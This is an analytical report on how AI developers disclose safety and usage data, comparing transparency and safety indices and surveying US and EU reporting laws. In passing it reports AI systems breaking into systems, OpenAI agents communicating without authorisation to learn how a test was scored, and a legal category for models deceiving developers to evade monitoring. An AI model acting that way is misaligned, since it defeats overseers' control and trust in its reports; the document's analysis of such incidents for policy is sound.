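These low scores are compatible with the partnership's finding of significant progress on usage. Most of the evidence for the Transparency Index dates from May and June 2025, before OpenAI published its study of ChatGPT use that September and turned it into Signals. Wan and colleagues also wanted figures for each company's flagship model, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship. OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users would not have met this requirement, because it counted users of a product that ran on several models.

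None of the 100 indicators covers whether a company discloses a harm rate. The closest ones measure whether it discloses misuse incidents and statistics on how it enforces its rules. A company could therefore score 100 without publishing how often its products harm anyone.

### Whether disclosure got worse in 2025

The average score in the Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 does not necessarily mean that companies became less transparent, because Wan and colleagues changed the test between the last two editions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same.

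The way the team gathered information also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted a report on their own practices and published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, only seven of the 13 companies submitted a report. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the Index that year, and all three scored below the average.

New companies can't explain the whole fall, because six of the companies the team had scored in 2024 also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Their average loss was 15.5 points, close to the fall in the overall average. Harder questions could still explain much of the fall, but at least one company, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, clearly disclosed less. It published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

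I think disclosure probably got worse at some companies, but the averages don't show by how much. The team could have separated changes in disclosure from changes in the indicators by also scoring the 2025 evidence on the 2024 indicators, just as a developer can run its old and new classifiers on the same sample.

For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the team searched public documents by hand and also had an AI agent search them. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company, and the people found extra information on eight. The team used both sets of findings. If careful researchers can miss that much, "not found" is weak evidence that a company has published nothing on an indicator.

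### Capability results and risk results

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company.

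Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes a similar imbalance. Almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test qualities such as fairness, truthfulness and safety, "remains sparse".

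System cards contain dozens of safety scores, but most come from each developer's own tests. The lack of results on shared tests is therefore evidence that safety scores are hard to compare, and only weak evidence that developers do little safety testing. For capabilities, each company has a reason to use the same tests as its rivals because it hopes to outscore them.

Stanford HAI also tracks incidents that others have documented. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case, added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An automated monitor run by the OECD found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The database favours English-language news and prominent cases, while the monitor collects news in many languages. Neither count has a denominator, so the 55% increase in the database could reflect more harm per user, more users or more reporters covering AI.

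Stanford HAI also lists the fall in the Transparency Index among its main findings, but it takes the figures from the Index, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Grading conduct as well as documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, judges how companies behave as well as what they publish. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

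Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3 and the institute appears to round down, so the C is right. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

The overall grade hides large differences between areas. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

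For the area called "current harms," the Future of Life Institute relies on shared benchmarks, technical protections such as watermarks, and publicly reported incidents, including lawsuits over suicides. It doesn't use harm rates, and it acknowledges that this approach probably understates the harm. It also can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in real use.

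Some of the ten indicators for sharing information concern useful documents, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could publish excellent data on harm and still do badly on that last indicator because it disagrees with a ban. Readers can't tell how much this affects a company's grade, because the experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

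The institute stopped collecting evidence for the grades on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, so the grades don't reflect either event.

### Why the rankings differ

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the Safety Index. The table ranks them only against one another.

| Company | Rank in the Transparency Index (2025) | Rank in the Safety Index (2026) | Safety Index score |
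| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2.66 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 0.65 |

Most companies' ranks differ by at most one place between the Transparency Index and the Safety Index. DeepSeek's rank differs the most because the Transparency Index has many indicators on how a company built its model. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download and described its design, and it earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model and 44% for computing power. It earned nothing for usage data, impact or monitoring after release. The Safety Index gives much more weight to plans for managing risk, and DeepSeek says little about safety and has not published a safety framework.

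xAI moves the other way. It came last in the Transparency Index, where it earned no points for information about risks or safeguards in the model. In the Safety Index it received a D for its safety framework, ahead of companies that have none, even though a reviewer called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel then gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. It gained from having a document and lost because of what its product did. The year between the two assessments may also have helped xAI, which has published more since then.

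A company's score on whistleblowing depends heavily on what the assessor measures. The Transparency Index has one whistleblowing indicator, which is whether the company discloses a policy to protect employees who report wrongdoing. The Safety Index has separate indicators for how openly the company shares its policy, how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Its panel thought the quality of Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. A company with a published policy and a history of punishing critics would still get its point in the Transparency Index.

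The same problem would arise with harm rates. An assessor could give credit for publishing any rate, for publishing a rate with its definition and error range, or for having a low rate. Giving credit for a low rate could backfire, because a company could improve its score by looking less carefully for harm. Until companies use the same definitions, giving credit for the quality of the measurement would be safer.

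### Whether the scores reward paperwork

Critics of disclosure scores can argue that they measure how much effort a company puts into filling out forms. The Transparency Index provides some evidence for this. Its team sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. After clarifications, corrections and new disclosures, the average company's score rose by 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19, though none of these changes made a model safer. Wan and colleagues themselves conclude that the scores depend considerably on companies' effort.

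Under the 2025 rules, a company generally earns a point for information it lacks if it says so and names the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both disclosed that they lack information on how their customers use their models. Their very high scores for usage data may partly reflect clear statements of what they don't know. Such statements are better than silence, but the public learns little from them about how people use the models.

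Wan and colleagues have tried to give companies less credit for empty disclosures. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of all language models. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for a reproducible risk test, a company must publish the code and prompts, which only IBM has done.

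Assessors' questions can also lead companies to publish more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they were doing it. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some because the Index team had asked.

These are good replies to the charge that the disclosures are worthless, but they don't make a transparency score a measure of safety, and the Index's designers don't present it as one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, but IBM's model isn't necessarily safer than that of Anthropic, which scored 46.

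Judging conduct, as the Safety Index does, avoids some of this problem. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on how companies respond to safety incidents and on military use. This approach depends more on the judgment of a few experts. Anyone can look up why a company lost a point in the Transparency Index, and the team reports how often its scorers agreed. For the Safety Index, the institute publishes its evidence and some of the experts' comments, but outsiders can't calculate how much the seven experts disagreed.

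Rankings may also have a limited effect on the biggest companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. If that's right, more rankings could lead xAI to disclose as much as Google does without leading Google to publish a harm rate.

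### Research on deployed systems

Independent researchers could fill part of the gap if they had the data. In a 2025 paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading AI companies and universities. Of these, 1,178 (about one in eight) concerned safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and that there was little research on systems already in use, including in high-risk areas like healthcare and finance.

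Counting papers measures how much attention a topic gets, not how much is known about it. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations would count as one paper, the same as a small laboratory experiment with 20 prompts. The sample also ends in March 2025, so it leaves out that analysis and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. But both came mainly from the companies' own researchers, so they don't weaken the argument that people outside the companies need better access.

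Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to usage logs, the records of what people ask deployed systems and how the systems respond. With these logs, researchers could draw their own random sample, measure how often a classifier is wrong and apply a definition of harm that the developer didn't choose. They could also repeat the measurement after a new model comes out. Researchers can't do any of this with the percentages that developers publish now.

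Privacy is the most serious objection, since logs contain medical questions, confessions and business secrets. To protect privacy, researchers could send the developer code to run on its own computers and receive only totals, with small groups removed as in Clio. This wouldn't help with customers who have zero data retention. For everyone else, the developer would still control which records the code could reach, but researchers could compare the number of conversations in those records with the user and message totals the company announces, and ask about any that were missing.

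## What the law requires developers to report

Researchers who want to study a chatbot's logs currently need the developer's permission. From January 2027, an EU law will give some of them a right to request data about ChatGPT. Laws in the EU and three US states require developers to report on safety, but none of the laws covered here requires them to publish a harm rate. The closest figure is a yearly count of the times companion chatbots refer users to crisis services, which California will start collecting in July 2027.

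### Six sets of rules

Three of the US laws cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of SB 315's duties start a year later. The three laws share a template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. In the EU, the AI Act covers models and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services.

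| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports to the public; critical incidents and risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days; internal risks normally every three months |
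| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and safety protocols to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Safety plans to the public; critical incidents to a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit; to the public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Incidents within 72 hours; audit report within 30 days of receiving it |
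| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office; a summary of training data to the public | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| EU DSA | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties from 45 million monthly EU users | User numbers and moderation reports to the public; risk assessments to the European Commission | User numbers twice a year; moderation reports yearly, or twice a year for the largest services |

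The laws differ just as much in what the public sees and what happens to companies that don't comply:

| Law | What the public sees | Numbers required | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Transparency reports; anonymised information on incidents from 2027 | No harm figures | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | The reported data, on a state website | Crisis referrals in a year | No set fine; injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
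| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans; the state office's yearly reports | No harm figures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | No harm figures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; sometimes a summary of the model report | Training computing power and energy use, for the AI Office | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
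| EU DSA | User numbers and moderation reports; later, risk assessments and audits | Users and moderation actions | 6% of global revenue |

Lawmakers use growth figures to decide which companies have to report the most. California places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU places them on services with at least 45 million monthly users. This is reasonable, since a bigger company can handle more paperwork and its mistakes affect more people. But most of these laws don't require companies to report how many of their users come to harm.

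The state penalties are very small relative to the largest developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. Only the state Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. A public lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers have less to worry about in California, because SB 53's fines apply only to those above the revenue threshold.

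### What a transparency report must contain

The basic list in SB 53 has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of these items covers the model's safety. Developers above the revenue threshold must add four summaries about catastrophic risk.

A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a suitable example. The table compares the four summaries with what OpenAI published in the card and related announcements.

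| Summary that SB 53 requires | OpenAI's disclosures about Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests and expert assessments of whether Astra could break into well-defended software |
| Results of those assessments | A Critical rating for cyberattacks and a score of 100% on one hacking test |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | An outside test of prompt injection by Gray Swan |
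| Other steps under the developer's own framework | Monitoring, limits on access, and a judgment that the safeguards were good enough |

OpenAI published far more than the law demands on some subjects. It could have left out Astra's results on over-refusal, factual errors and conversations about mental health, because none of these is a catastrophic risk. The third item requires the least. Gray Swan's test wasn't an assessment of catastrophic risk, and even for those assessments the law only requires a developer to describe the extent of outside involvement, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

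SB 53 also doesn't require any particular test, sample size or score. A developer could replace a page of results with a one-paragraph summary and still comply, as long as the summary was fair. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect but won't help readers compare them if every developer still uses its own tests.

SB 53 makes developers disclose sooner and increases their liability for false statements. xAI published its system card for Grok 4 six weeks after the model's release, before the law took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer that did this now would break the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in blog posts as well as system cards, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

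SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because the law counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. Large developers must instead send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the public doesn't see these summaries.

### Incidents that developers must report

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

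- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

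A single incident counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

California's definition is so narrow that it may not cover the best-documented safety incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. No deaths, injuries or damage on that scale have come to light, so only the fourth heading could have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's agents did communicate in ways it hadn't authorised, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and it isn't obvious that they deceived OpenAI in order to escape its controls.

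If the incident was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it on 20 July, until 4 August, to tell the state. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The 72-hour limit was among the most disputed parts of the negotiations in New York, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until an investigation is finished. California and Illinois also require developers to warn the relevant authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

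A person's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the definition, even if the chatbot had clearly contributed to it. The same is true of ordinary fraud and most hacking done with a model's help. These laws cover catastrophes, so a state that wants to know how often chatbots harm individuals needs a different law.

### Independent audits in Illinois

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

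These rules are stricter than the terms on which Anthropic hired Accenture as an embedded evaluator, because a court might well treat the two companies' joint business group as a financial interest.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a clean audit by following it. The auditor does not have to rerun safety tests or estimate a harm rate, whereas financial auditors have to form an opinion on the financial figures themselves.

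### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documents include figures on the computing power and energy used in training. Providers must also publish a summary of each model's training data. The summary is mainly useful to people, such as authors, who want to know whether a company used their work, and it contains nothing about harm.

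Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the US threshold. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this group, and the number of registered users is one of the factors it considers.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

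A provider that follows the Code sends the AI Office a detailed model report with its risk assessment, test results and reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It publishes a summary only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider can leave out trade secrets and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

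The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to someone's mental health. The Act counts deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify. But the provider sends these reports to the authorities rather than publishing them.

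### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). The Commission designated it because it is a "hybrid service" that answers questions partly by searching the web, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the designation.

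The DSA is the only one of these six regimes that requires a public user count. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026, up 17% from 159.1 million in the previous six months. The figure has a legal definition, a stated period and a regular schedule, which is more than most announcements of weekly users have. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT without its search feature, and OpenAI warns readers not to use the figure for other purposes.

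The DSA also requires reports on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains what is counted in the company's spreadsheets for that year, including user reports and actions OpenAI took on its own initiative. OpenAI received no government orders under the relevant part of the law to remove illegal content or provide information. The spreadsheets follow a standard EU template, but safety tests have no such template.

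Dividing moderation actions by users gives an enforcement rate rather than a harm rate, and only if both figures cover the same services. Suppose OpenAI reported 1.6 million account suspensions for a year (an invented number). Divided by 159.1 million users, that would be about 1%, but the suspensions would cover all of ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, while the user count covers only search. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions, and one piece of content can lead to several actions.

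The figures on speed also need careful reading. For broad categories, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If it handled 10,000 reports of one kind in a median of one hour and ten of another kind in a median of 99 hours, the category's figure would be 50 hours, even though about half of all the reports took an hour or less.

The designation could eventually lead to better evidence. OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and an outside auditor will check its compliance every year. However, the law doesn't require these assessments to include a harm rate. Companies don't have to publish them until three months after receiving the audit report, so OpenAI's first assessment could stay private into 2028.

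Under the DSA, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). In principle, researchers could ask for a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed and estimate how often the answers were dangerous.

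It is uncertain whether they could get ordinary chats, because the designation is based on ChatGPT's search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. OpenAI could also ask regulators to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. If regulators approve a request for chats, the DSA would be the most likely of these laws to lead to a public harm rate that doesn't come from the developer.

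Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) points out that the AI Act and the DSA are not neatly aligned. The AI Act applies to the model and the DSA to the service, so harm from the same conversation could come under both.

### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243 will come closer than the other state laws to requiring a harm figure for ordinary users. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and the state must post the data online. The first reports, due from July 2027, should cover 2026.

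It isn't clear which general chatbots the law covers. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT and Claude give human-like answers and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, so the law probably covers them, but OpenAI and Anthropic might argue otherwise.

The count is of referrals rather than people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of possible suicidal planning. If ChatGPT gave each of them one referral a week, the yearly total would be about 62 million. Another chatbot that repeated the crisis number after every alarming message would have a far higher count for the same amount of distress.

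As with bans, a higher count could mean only that detection improved. The count also doesn't show whether the rest of the chatbot's answer was safe, or whether anybody called the number.

The law makes it harder to calculate a referral rate because the report may include only the listed items, and the total number of users isn't one of them. Readers could divide by the company's announced user count instead, but the law doesn't state whether operators should count referrals worldwide or only in California. If they count only California's, dividing by worldwide users would make the rate look far too low. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report the results.

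### Public and confidential reporting

Confidential reporting removes the main reasons for delay, because a developer can safely tell the authorities about an incident before anyone has fixed the flaw or found the cause. Without confidentiality, the developer's lawyers would have a reason to keep early reports as short and vague as possible. Officials who receive reports from several developers may also notice that the same attack has worked on two of them.

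California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, along with summaries of risks from internal use, so the public can't check whether the reporting system works. If a developer files a misleading report, the victims and independent researchers who could spot the mistake may never see it.

From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report on critical incidents, using anonymised and combined information. Illinois must do the same by January 2029. These reports may be vague, because there are so few frontier developers that any detail could identify one of them. They could also reassure people too much. If California's first report showed no critical incidents in a year that included the attack on Hugging Face, many readers would conclude that nothing serious had happened.

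NCMEC also keeps the evidence it receives confidential, but it pressures companies by naming those that file poor reports, which a state report that doesn't name companies can't do.

Employees are another check on confidential reports. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover warnings to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The employees who believe OpenAI fired them over their contact with evaluators would therefore have to look for protection elsewhere, even if they are right.

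### The White House Accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so companies won't be fined for ignoring it, and it doesn't replace any of the state laws.

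Congress could pass a federal law that overrides state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. It had not done so by early December, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states as still acting without a comprehensive federal law. The main attempts to override state laws so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission, according to *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it couldn't repeal them.

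The most important bill here is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. The original version would stop states from placing new duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to override SB 243, because the federal bill is aimed at frontier developers and preserves protections for minors.

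On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would now let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. Three days after the outline's release, governors from both parties asked Congress to preserve states' authority (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

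"More protective" could be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law gave developers five days to report an incident but covered any break-in by an AI agent, while Illinois kept its 72-hour limit and its narrow definition. The Illinois rule would produce faster reports but cover only a few extreme events, far fewer than the federal law. A court would have to decide whether the Illinois rule still applied.

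## Proposals for a common safety report

Whether Congress or the states write the rules, someone will have to decide what goes into a safety report. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US campaign group, told California's AI working group that companies test for the same danger by different methods, so outsiders can't compare the results directly. It also warned that companies may drop voluntary promises when their business incentives change.

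Several groups have proposed a common format. Most proposals would have companies use the same headings or describe their tests in the same way. Only the oldest, *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), is mainly about how often harm happens in real use.

### Common headings

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, propose that every developer regularly publish a report on the same 100 items. They took the idea from social media companies and the items from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. The items cover how a model is made (including its training data and the wages of the people who prepared it), the model itself, and its use after release. A developer that can't or won't report an item should still list it, mark it as unavailable and explain why if possible, so that readers don't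 have to spot the omission themselves, as they do with an ordinary system card.

A fixed list of required figures can make companies disclose numbers they would be unlikely to publish voluntarily. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act made the social media platform X report how many moderators it had for each language. X had more than 2,000 whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Polish and three other languages.

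The 100 items include usage reports, the people a model affects, tests for harm and the enforcement of the developer's rules, but none is specifically a harm rate. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using a random sample to estimate how often users break the rules, but a developer could still fill in the enforcement item with the number of accounts it has banned.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their list with six government policies in early 2024 and found that together the policies covered 43 of the 100 items. Only the EU AI Act, then still a draft, covered usage reports, and no policy covered the people a model affects.

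To make a sample report, Bommasani and colleagues had to combine entries from nine developers, and they still had nothing for 18 items, including several on usage and impact. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* then came with a report on each company, which the company had checked. The Index team called these "rudimentary forms" of the proposed reports. Fewer companies took part in the Index in 2025.

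Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a much shorter list of legal requirements. A large developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks. It would also publish a system card when it released each model, and update the card if it substantially changed the model. It would have to certify that it was following its own framework, and lying about this would be illegal. Anthropic's example cutoffs for a "large" developer are about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. The developer would choose its own tests and units, and it wouldn't have to report usage or harm rates.

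Anthropic and its main rivals already published documents like these, so the proposal would have required little more of them. Anthropic replies that a law would stop companies from withdrawing the documents as models become more powerful. California's SB 53 now requires both documents from large developers. Anthropic endorsed that law, partly because it leaves developers free to choose their safety measures.

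The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that committed to the first round, which produced 25 reports.

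The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It is simpler and has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. The OECD invites organisations to update their answers every year. More than 50 had pledged to take part by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Meta and xAI aren't on the list of pledges, though Anthropic answered the first questionnaire.

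The answers can be very general. One question in the first version is whether an organisation uses quantitative measures of risk. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers yes and gives "frequency of flagged outputs" as an example, but doesn't give the frequency. Its answer on outside testing gives the number of people who tried to find weaknesses in GPT-4o before release (more than 100, from 29 countries), which measures effort and not what they found. The report's stated period is the second quarter of 2025, but it came out on 15 April, two weeks into that quarter, so OpenAI can't have measured anything over the full period.

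Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its first answer, on how the company defines risk, by referring readers elsewhere. This does not break the rules of the exercise, because the OECD mostly asks organisations what they do rather than how well it works.

The OECD analysed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the analysis found that many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. Answers like OpenAI's can support that kind of conclusion, but nobody could use them to tell whether a product had become safer.

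### Describing tests in the same way

Two companies may have run the same test differently. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Google once compared Gemini's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, directly with GPT-4's, although Gemini had seen 32 worked examples first and GPT-4 only five.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, such as whether a developer states the number of questions, the exact model version and human experts' score. A reader gives one point for each criterion the developer meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the model's own report, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in someone else's paper.

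One criterion is whether the developer explains what a score would mean and decided this before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, science students score 60%. The developer announces in advance that a lower score for the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert laboratory skills, while 60% or more would call for further testing. This prevents the developer from choosing a convenient interpretation after seeing the result.

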